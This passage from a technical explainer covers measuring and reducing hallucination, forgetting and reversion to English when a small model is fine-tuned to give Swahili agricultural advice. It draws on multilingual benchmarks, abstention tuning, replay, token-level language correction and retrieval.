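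The calculation of the CoCo-CoLa ratio assumes that no correct answer reads the same in both languages. If 10 of the 40 correct Swahili answers were bare names such as "Dodoma", the ratio would be 30/45, or 0.67.

A scorer that accepts only Swahili answers reports 40% accuracy and counts the 15 correct English answers as wrong. If the base model, prompted with Swahili examples, had answered 55 of the questions correctly in Swahili, the team would see accuracy fall by 15 points and might conclude that tuning had erased knowledge. But when correct answers in either language count, accuracy is 55% both before and after tuning. The tuned model is as accurate overall but gives some of its correct answers in English.

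Of the wrong answers, which the CoCo-CoLa ratio excludes, 43% (15 of 35) were in English, compared with 27% (15 of 55) of the correct answers. That would fit the idea that missing knowledge encourages a switch to English, but the sample is too small to show it. Half of the English answers were wrong, compared with a third of the Swahili answers, and the 95% interval for that 17-point difference runs from about −5 to 38 points.

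The language consistency figure is uncertain too. For an observed share p̂ of n answers, the Wilson interval is

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p̂ = 0.7 and n = 100, the interval runs from about 60% to 78%. A second version of the model that scored 75% on another 100 prompts could easily be no better.

### Error rates in low-resource languages

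Most hallucination tests are in English, and results in other languages are generally worse. Thoresen and Smart (2026), in *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, compared five models in English, Danish, German and Icelandic. The smallest, Qwen3-0.6B, hallucinated at least once in up to 60% of its answers, and its rate was highest in Icelandic. Larger models generally did better, and rates were higher in languages with fewer resources. Thoresen and Smart detected hallucinations with classifiers trained on synthetic examples. If those classifiers are less accurate in Icelandic, some of the difference between languages may be measurement error.

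A low rate can also be an illusion. Trivedi, Shaikh and Sharma (2026), in *So, How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate on Low-Resource Languages?*, put 99 questions about the disease mpox to several models in Burmese. A second model compared each answer with the reference and labelled it as entailed by the reference, contradicting it or neutral. The researchers defined the hallucination rate as

H = contradictions / (entailed + neutral + contradictions)

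With no solved examples, SeaLLM (1.5 billion parameters) had a rate of 5.05%, or 5 answers in 99, compared with 19.2% for Llama 3.1 8B. But 40% to 50% of SeaLLM's answers were very generic. Vague answers usually count as neutral, which adds them to the denominator but not the numerator, so SeaLLM's low rate was largely due to its vague answers.

Trivedi and colleagues also tested models in Armenian on 50 questions. HyGPT, with 10 billion parameters, had a hallucination rate of 24% when the prompt included a paragraph containing the answer and 56% when it didn't. The increase was far smaller for the two bigger models. Human checks showed that automatic hallucination rates in a low-resource language can be wrong in either direction. When HyGPT had no paragraph, people judged 9 of the answers labeled as entailed to be false, so 56% was probably too low. When Llama 3.1 70B, a larger model, had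 the paragraph, people judged 9 of the 13 answers labeled as contradictions to be true.

### Model judges in other languages

Many teams use a large language model as the judge because human grading is slow, but these judges perform worse outside English. In *Halluverse-M^3*, Abdaljalil, Sharma and colleagues (2026) compared English, Arabic, Hindi and Turkish, and found that models detected hallucinations best in English and worst in Hindi. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reviews studies in which judges' agreement with people was often low to moderate. In one study, GPT-4o and human graders had a Cohen's kappa of 0.42 on whether a text made an assumption about gender, but 0.03 on the text's quality. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

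Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri (2026), in *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge*, tested LLM judges in English, Spanish and Basque. Each judge scored answers from 1 to 5, and the researchers measured how closely its scores correlated with reference scores. On a benchmark scored by people, the correlation for GPT-5.2 was 0.68 in English and 0.61 in Basque. For an 8-billion-parameter judge adapted to Basque, it was 0.30 in English and 0.21 in Basque.

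Tuning that small judge on scored examples raised its Basque correlation to 0.74 on a test built like its training data, but only to 0.31 on the human-scored benchmark. Tuning the 70-billion-parameter version lowered its Basque correlation on that benchmark from 0.42 to 0.34, and its judgements of factual accuracy were among those that got worse. Like the maize model, a narrowly tuned judge has trouble outside its training domain.

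When suitable training data existed, judges worked better with the scoring instructions in English and only the question and answer in the other language. Judges trained this way reached a correlation of 0.73, against 0.56 for those trained on fully translated material. No arrangement was clearly best on the human-scored benchmark. The maize team could write its grading instructions in English, but it should have two Swahili speakers grade the same 100 answers as the judge. It should compare their grades with the judge's separately for correct, wrong and abstained answers, since a judge may identify correct facts but misclassify a polite Swahili refusal.

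### The effect of the random seed

The Wilson interval accounts only for chance in the selection of test prompts, but training results also vary by chance. Kirouane and Petrocheilos, who also found the language lock in their Greek experiments, trained a version of the 36-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 three times, changing only the random seed, which sets the adapter's starting values and the order of the examples.

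| Seed | Accuracy | Answers without the requested final line | Greek share of the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2% | 10% | 100% |
| 43 | 68.7% | 41% | 100% |
| 44 | 76.4% | 3% | 100% |

The best and worst runs differ by 7.7 points, more than any effect of data or training recipe that the researchers had measured by comparing single runs. The worst run also left out the requested answer line far more often, so part of its low score may come from formatting errors. The researchers estimate that reliably detecting a 6.3-point difference would take about 11 training runs per recipe, and a 3.2-point difference about 40.

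Three runs of one model give only a rough idea of the spread, and the researchers estimate the standard deviation at between 2.3 and 27.7 points. Small models may vary more or less than this one. The language of the reasoning did not change with the seed, although its score was already 100%, which left little room for variation. Tuning a 1.5-billion-parameter model takes little compute, so the maize team can train each version with several seeds and report every result. Otherwise the team may attribute a gain to a new dataset when it was due to chance.

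### Faulty instruments

Kirouane and Petrocheilos also describe six faults in their own tests, most of which had already led them to a false conclusion.

| Fault | Effect |
|---|---|
| The scorer took the last option mentioned instead of the requested answer line | A false advantage of 29.8 points for the tuned model on one test |
| Commonsense questions asked for long reasoning | An apparent loss of 3.0 points became a gain of 1.7 when the prompt asked for only a letter |
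| 175 of 450 logic questions shared a run of 13 words with the training pool | Removing them changed scores by 0.7 to 22.2 points, depending on the model |
| The model family that wrote training examples also translated test questions | The base model scored 95.6% on human translations and 90.7% on machine translations, while the tuned models did slightly better on the machine ones |
| The scorer read numbers by English rules | It read the Greek "114.200" (114,200) as 114.2 and marked right answers wrong |
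| A default setting turned off reasoning | The team measured the wrong mode for four hours under the right file name |

Small teams are particularly at risk of the translation fault because they often use one large model to write both the training data and the test. The tuned model has then been trained on the large model's style of Greek or Swahili, while the base model has not. A check for copied questions won't reveal this, because the training data and the test share only a style. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found the fault using 250 questions translated by people.

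The number fault affected only 5 of 1,100 mathematics answers, but it penalised the model for following Greek convention. Swahili answers can also be scored wrongly. A model may write 1,470 as *elfu moja mia nne na sabini*, which a scorer that searches for digits will miss. Swahili speakers also count the hours from sunrise, so *saa moja asubuhi*, literally "hour one in the morning", means seven o'clock. A scorer that interprets it as one o'clock would mark correct advice on when to water seedlings as a hallucination.

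## Ways to reduce the two failures

Each cause of failure needs its own remedy. If the maize model guesses at things the base model never knew, the team has to change the training answers so that they discourage guessing. Forgetting requires training that preserves old behaviour, and reversion requires steering the model's choice of language. If the model simply lacks the facts, it needs an outside source for them. Every remedy has drawbacks, and some work against each other.

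### Training only on what the base model knows

Recall Rewrite, Becker and colleagues' method for editing an existing tuning set, includes their test of which claims a base model knows. A larger model, gpt-5-mini, first sets aside the claims that need no stored knowledge, such as opinions. The base model then answers each of the five questions about each remaining claim twice. Finally, gpt-5-mini rewrites the training answer without the claims that drew too few supporting answers or too many contradicting ones. If too little is left, it replaces the answer with a refusal.

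One training answer stated that dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe. Qwen 3 4B gave 27% all ten times, which is dark matter's share of mass and energy combined, so the method deleted a true sentence. Across 3,467 English examples, the method removed 21% of the claims that needed knowledge and produced 302 refusals, for about $44 in fees.

The table compares ordinary tuning with Recall Rewrite on descriptions of 500 varied subjects and biographies of 500 people.

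| Model and test | Refusals | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 4B, varied subjects | 2 → 55 | 8,059 → 6,157 | 76.6% → 84.2% |
| Qwen 3 4B, biographies | 4 → 252 | 5,061 → 2,561 | 36.0% → 56.2% |
| OLMo 3 7B, varied subjects | 6 → 40 | 7,830 → 6,730 | 77.9% → 82.7% |
| OLMo 3 7B, biographies | 3 → 120 | 5,347 → 3,730 | 37.3% → 47.3% |

Qwen's biographies became more reliable but contained half as many true statements. Most of the refusals were justified. The new model declined to discuss 252 people. The ordinary model had described 248 of them, and for 224 of those, fewer than 40% of its claims were true. On varied subjects, 8 of the 55 refusals replaced a description that was at least 70% true. Qwen's average on four general tests, including coding and mathematics, fell by only 0.9 points.

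Much of the improvement on obscure people came from the refusals in the training set. When Becker and colleagues kept only 100 of them, the share of Qwen's biography claims that were supported fell from 56.2% to 43.9%. On varied subjects the share hardly changed, at 82.8%.

The sorting also makes mistakes. About 19% of the deleted claims were removed because too few answers supported them, although no answer contradicted them. In seven cases, gpt-5-mini wrote a refusal even though it had removed no claims.

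### Teaching a model to abstain

R-Tuning is a more direct method. As Wee and Baghdadi did, it replaces the reference answer with "I don't know" wherever the model gets a training question wrong. An, Lou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Purging the Gray Zone* that many of these labels are unreliable, because a lucky guess makes an unknown fact look known and a badly formatted answer makes a known fact look unknown.

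Their alternative, GeoDe, reads the model's hidden state x at the last token of the question, before the model has written anything. A simple classifier, or probe, learns weights w and a constant b so that w·x + b is positive for questions the model answers correctly and negative for the rest. The distance from the boundary,

d(x) = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖

indicates how clear the case is. An and colleagues kept the clearest 25% of the training questions, labelled them by the sign of w·x + b, and tuned on those alone.

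The results have two scores, each out of 100. The answering score is high if the model still answers the questions it knew and is seldom wrong when it answers. The abstaining score is high if the model declines the questions it did not know and few others. The table gives both scores for Llama 3 8B Instruct, tuned on TriviaQA.

| Test questions | Prompt that asks it to abstain when unsure | R-Tuning | GeoDe |
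|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 78.7 / 35.3 | 77.3 / 71.6 | 80.9 / 73.7 |
| Natural Questions | 61.4 / 56.3 | 47.0 / 78.1 | 54.0 / 78.4 |
| SciQ (science exams) | 83.3 / 5.6 | 69.9 / 58.2 | 81.9 / 58.5 |
| SimpleQA | 14.6 / 64.0 | 14.6 / 96.1 | 18.4 / 94.8 |

Compared with the prompt alone, R-Tuning lowered the answering score only slightly on TriviaQA but by about 14 points on Natural Questions and SciQ. GeoDe recovered half of that loss on Natural Questions and most of it on SciQ. Its advantage was smaller on Qwen3-8B, where it scored 81.8 for answering on SciQ, below R-Tuning's 86.5.

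All four sets contain short factual questions in English, so this is an easy test of transfer. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites earlier findings that trained abstention transfers poorly between domains and that later tuning can erode it. The maize team should therefore train the model to answer *sijui* to questions from many subjects, since a model that has seen it only after questions about seed may not use it for questions about lakes.

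Needless refusals can be common. Becker and colleagues tested Qwen 3 4B on equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, and their precision and recall figures imply the following rates.

| How the unanswerable questions were made | Unanswerable questions declined, ordinary tuning → Recall Rewrite | Answerable questions declined, ordinary tuning → Recall Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| False premises | 57% → 64% | 12% → 23% |
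| Invented concepts | 44% → 66% | 12% → 27% |
| Real questions with a noun replaced by an invented one | 51% → 79% | 24% → 47% |

The share of questions the model handled correctly, by answering or declining as appropriate, changed by less than four percentage points in each row. The model mainly became more likely to decline, and was hardly better at selecting which questions to decline.

A refusal is more useful if it tells the user what to do next. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trains Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to decline first and then ask a clarifying question or name the missing information. If a user asked for yesterday's maize price in Kibaigwa, such a model could explain that it has no current prices.

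### Replay against forgetting

Replay mixes material that represents the old behaviour into the new training. The total loss becomes

L = L_new + λ L_replay

where λ sets the strength of the second term. This term can be the ordinary next-token loss on the replayed text. It can also be the KL divergence between the starting model's predictions and the tuned model's, which penalises any change on that text.

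Few developers publish their pretraining data, so in *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025) replayed open web text during fine-tuning instead. They tuned Qwen 2.5 Instruct models with LoRA on 1,000 examples of one task at a time, such as writing headlines. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's average score on six general benchmarks fell by 9.3 points. Adding one web passage per training example reduced the drop to 2.2 points, and also adding a light KL penalty reduced it to 1.3, with no reduction in what the model learned. A penalty ten times as strong reduced the drop to 0.4 points but halved the gain on the new task. Replaying one passage per example doubles the computation.

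A model can also generate its own replay text. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, sampled passages from Llama 3.2 1B Instruct by giving it only a start-of-text marker, then tuned it to write Verilog, a language for designing circuits. A KL penalty almost eliminated forgetting, whether applied to these passages or to another developer's pretraining text. But replaying the other developer's text with the ordinary next-token loss caused more forgetting than no replay, perhaps because the model had to learn a new distribution. The same kind of replay had helped in Riemer and colleagues' study, so its effect depends on the set-up. The KL penalty is the safer choice because it reduced forgetting in both studies.

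Replay cannot add capacity to a model that has none left. Marek and colleagues cite measurements that language models store roughly 2 to 4 bits per parameter. They pretrained models of 6 million parameters on English, then tuned them on Spanish with a KL penalty. A model pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter learned Spanish without getting worse at English, but one pretrained on 17,000 tokens per parameter lost English as it improved in Spanish, however they set the penalty. Today's small models are close to the second case. Liquid AI's 1.7-billion-parameter LFM3, for example, saw about 13,000 tokens per parameter.

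This limit probably matters little for 2,000 question-answer pairs. The pairs contain an estimated 600,000 bits, about 0.02% of what a 1.5-billion-parameter model can hold at 2 bits per parameter. The limit would matter more if the team first trained the model on a large body of Swahili text to improve its Swahili.

### InstructReplay

*InstructReplay* (Shi, Kou and Zhou, 2026) studied fine-tuning on question-answer pairs that state new facts, the kind of training the maize team used. Shi, Kou and Zhou fine-tuned three instruction-tuned models of 3 to 4 billion parameters on 9,600 pairs about either energy engineering or recent biomedical research. Scores on four benchmarks that require a written answer fell by 35 points on average. On MMLU, which they scored from the probabilities of the answer options, the average change was under half a point.

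Much of the apparent forgetting was therefore a change in how the models answered. On a test of instruction following, the median answer shrank from 190 words to 20. One model, asked to write a letter in lower case urging a friend to vote, wrote only "Please go and vote in the upcoming election."

In InstructReplay, the starting model first answers 9,600 general instructions, once each. Every training step combines 32 new question-answer pairs with 32 of these saved answers. A KL penalty with λ = 0.25 keeps the model's predictions close to the starting model's at each token of the saved answers. The table compares this with other replay material, in percentage points averaged over the three models and two subjects.

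| Material under the penalty | Gain on new facts | Loss on general tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.2 | 28.1 |
| The new training answers | 14.0 | 20.6 |
| Text sampled from a start-of-text marker | 15.6 | 9.2 |
| General instructions with a dataset's answers | 15.7 | 7.5 |
| General instructions with the model's own answers | 15.5 | 2.4 |

With the same next-token loss used for the dataset's answers, the model's own answers led to a 3.1-point decline, so the source of the answers mattered more than the form of the penalty. Self-distillation, in which the starting model rewords the new training answers, still left an 11.5-point decline. LoRA without replay lost 13.7 points and gained only 5.1 on the new facts.

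Training on the biomedical pairs took at most 2.2 hours of GPU time per model. The general tests resembled the replayed instructions, so abilities missing from the replay set may be less well protected. Shi and colleagues did not measure which language the models answered in.

### Correcting the token where the language changes

A team can reduce reversion by adding other languages to the tuning mix, retraining the last layers or switching off selected neurons. Token-level policy optimisation (TLPO), from Choo and colleagues, trains directly on the confusion point. The model answers a prompt, and a detector finds the first token in a wrong language. The method takes the 16 likeliest tokens at that position and extends each by three more, which is enough to reveal its language. Each candidate i, with probability pᵢ and a reward Rᵢ that depends on its language, then gets the training signal

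Aᵢ = pᵢ(Rᵢ − μ) / Z

where μ is the average reward weighted by probability, and Z scales the signals so that their absolute values add up to 1. Training raises the probability of tokens with a positive signal and lowers the others, with a KL penalty against large changes.

For example, suppose the candidates are an English word with a probability of 0.6 and two Swahili words with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1. If the reward is 1 for Swahili and 0 for English, μ is 0.4 and the signals are −0.5, 0.375 and 0.125. The signals for the two Swahili words have the same three-to-one ratio as their probabilities, so the training should have little effect on which of them the model prefers.

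Choo and colleagues trained the four small models from their tests separately for each of the four target languages, once allowing English words and once counting English as an error.

| Average over models and languages | Untuned | Ordinary tuning | TLPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean answers, English allowed | 96.7% | 99.1% | 99.2% |
| Accuracy on other tasks | 58.4% | 50.7% | 58.1% |
| Clean answers, English an error | 63.3% | 47.2% | 77.6% |
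| Accuracy on other tasks | 58.2% | 50.7% | 56.2% |

The 99.2% does not show whether the model reverted to English, because that version of the training never penalised English. Under the strict rule, the share of clean answers rose from 83.5% to 96.4% for prompts in the target language. It rose from 43.9% to 57.3% when an English prompt asked for another language, but the share of words in the target language barely changed (78.1% to 78.7%), so long stretches of English must have remained. Each run took 6 to 10 hours on eight H100 processors.

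The detector ignores capitalised words, units of measurement, web addresses and function names, so training does not discourage terms such as "DAP". Under the strict rule, a lower-case borrowed word counts as an error even where a competent writer would use it. The detector would also accept any English word as Swahili, because it identifies languages by script and both use the Latin alphabet. For Swahili, the team would need a word-level language identifier instead, and its mistakes would introduce errors into the reward.

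### Boosting the target language

Ukarapol, Sarapat and Chukamphaeng (2026), in *Language-Aware Token Boosting*, change the scores during generation and leave the model as it is. Before the software converts scores into probabilities, it adds a constant to every token of the target language:

zᵢ′ = zᵢ + α

If English opening tokens have a total probability of 0.6 and Swahili ones 0.4, adding α = 2 to the Swahili tokens' logits raises their total probability to 0.83. Tokens within each group keep their relative probabilities. An adaptive version adds α only when the probabilities of the most likely target-language token and the most likely other token differ by less than a threshold β.

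The researchers tested boosting by having Llama 3 8B Instruct summarise news in eight languages. They compared it with simpler prompts and with a version of the model tuned on multilingual conversations. The table shows the share of summaries written in the wrong language for four of the eight languages.

| Language | No language named | Language named in the prompt | Multilingual tuning | Boosting | Adaptive boosting |
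|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 98.3% | 5.6% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Chinese | 98.9% | 9.1% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Korean | 99.6% | 27.3% | 12.4% | 10.4% | 11.5% |
| French | 40.6% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.3% |

Naming the language in the prompt achieved most of the improvement and added no overhead. Plain boosting did not measurably slow the model, but with the adaptive version it generated 27% fewer tokens per second.

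Plain boosting can suppress a foreign word that belongs in the answer. Adaptive boosting doesn't override confident choices, so it would keep "DAP" if that word had a probability of 0.9 and the best Swahili alternative had 0.05. But it would also keep an English opening with a probability of 0.9.

Ukarapol and colleagues identify tokens by script and acknowledge that this works less well for languages written in Latin letters. French was the only such language they tested, and boosting did not improve results in French once the prompt named the language. For Swahili, a simpler option is to name the language and supply the first word or two of the answer. Nie and colleagues roughly doubled the pass rate in Llama 3 8B by replacing a single token, which suggests that a Swahili opening would help.

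### Retrieving documents

Retrieval, unlike these methods, can give the model facts it lacks. It searches a collection of documents and places the best passages in the prompt. The team could store how long Tumaini 3 takes to mature in a seed catalogue and correct it later without retraining the model.

A small model may still use the passages badly. Chen and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B on 100 difficult questions of each kind, with a prompt that allowed "I don't know".

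| Questions | Right, without → with retrieval | Wrong, without → with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Films | 26% → 35% | 41% → 55% |
| Finance | 10% → 19% | 41% → 55% |
| Simple | 15% → 24% | 39% → 50% |
| Several steps or calculation | 12% → 24% | 50% → 59% |

Retrieval turned abstentions into answers, and in three of the four groups it added more wrong answers than right ones. The search was basic and the model dates from 2024, so a current system may do better. *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites research that found the opposite error, in which models given retrieved passages declined to answer too often, in patterns tied to their confidence in the context.

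### Checking whether a prompt is in scope

A scope check runs before the answer and determines whether the small model should reply, decline or pass the prompt to a larger model. Chen and colleagues built a version for a competition. Llama 3 8B labelled each question's domain and answered from retrieved text. The system used that answer if the question was about films, a domain in which the model hallucinated less. Otherwise it passed the question to a Llama 2 7B model that they had tuned to say "i don't know" to most kinds of question.

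On 300 questions, the combination gave about eight more right answers than the cautious model alone (2.6 percentage points) and about four more hallucinated ones (1.3 points). These figures combine mistakes in labelling the domain with mistakes in answering, so the error rate of the check itself can't be calculated from them. Separate error rates for scope checks on small models are hard to find.

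The nearest substitute for a separate check is a model that declines questions it can't answer. On questions with an invented noun, the Recall Rewrite version of Qwen 3 4B failed to decline 21% of the unanswerable questions and declined 47% of the answerable ones. At those rates, if 800 of 1,000 prompts were answerable, the model would decline about 536 prompts, of which about 378, or 71%, would be answerable. Passing the declined prompts to a larger model avoids most of that loss, but a farmer without a phone signal cannot use one.

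An and colleagues' probe is a better starting point than checking the question's topic, because it estimates whether the model can answer, whatever the subject. The team would have to train the probe on Swahili questions and measure its errors on subjects absent from its training.

### Where the remedies conflict in the maize model

Knowledge-aligned tuning would delete the fact about Tumaini 3 because the base model does not know it. The team can avoid this by putting the catalogue entry in the training prompt. Becker and colleagues count only the claims that a model must supply from memory, so an answer that repeats the entry is still aligned. The test of what the model knows should be in Swahili, because an English test could leave the depth of Lake Tanganyika in the training answers even if the model cannot recall it in Swahili.

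Replay conflicts with language consistency because the text that base models write from a start-of-text marker is mostly English, as Takase and Honda found. Replay text made this way would mainly protect the model's English. A tuning mix that was one-tenth non-English was enough to keep Command R Base almost always in the language of the prompt, so the maize team should include Swahili in its replay set.

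Swahili prompts alone are not enough if the starting model tends to answer them in English, because a KL penalty on its predictions preserves that tendency. The team could collect several answers to each prompt, discard those in English and train on the rest with the next-token loss. In Shi and colleagues' comparison, this loss worked almost as well as the KL penalty. The combination of filtering and next-token loss appears untested for language reversion.

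Replay can also preserve guessing, because the starting model's saved answers include made-up claims. Becker and colleagues trained Qwen 3 4B on the base model's own answers to knowledge questions and found that only 34.0% of its biographical claims were supported, compared with 36.0% after ordinary tuning. The replay set should therefore favour tasks that need few stored facts, such as rewriting a letter, and use *sijui* ("I don't know") as the answer to factual questions the model gets wrong.

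If retrieval adds English passages about fertiliser to the prompt, they could make the model less likely to answer in the language of the question, as English instructions did with Qwen-3-32B, a larger model. To avoid this, the team can translate its documents into Swahili in advance and have a Swahili speaker check them, which is practical for a seed catalogue but not for the open web.
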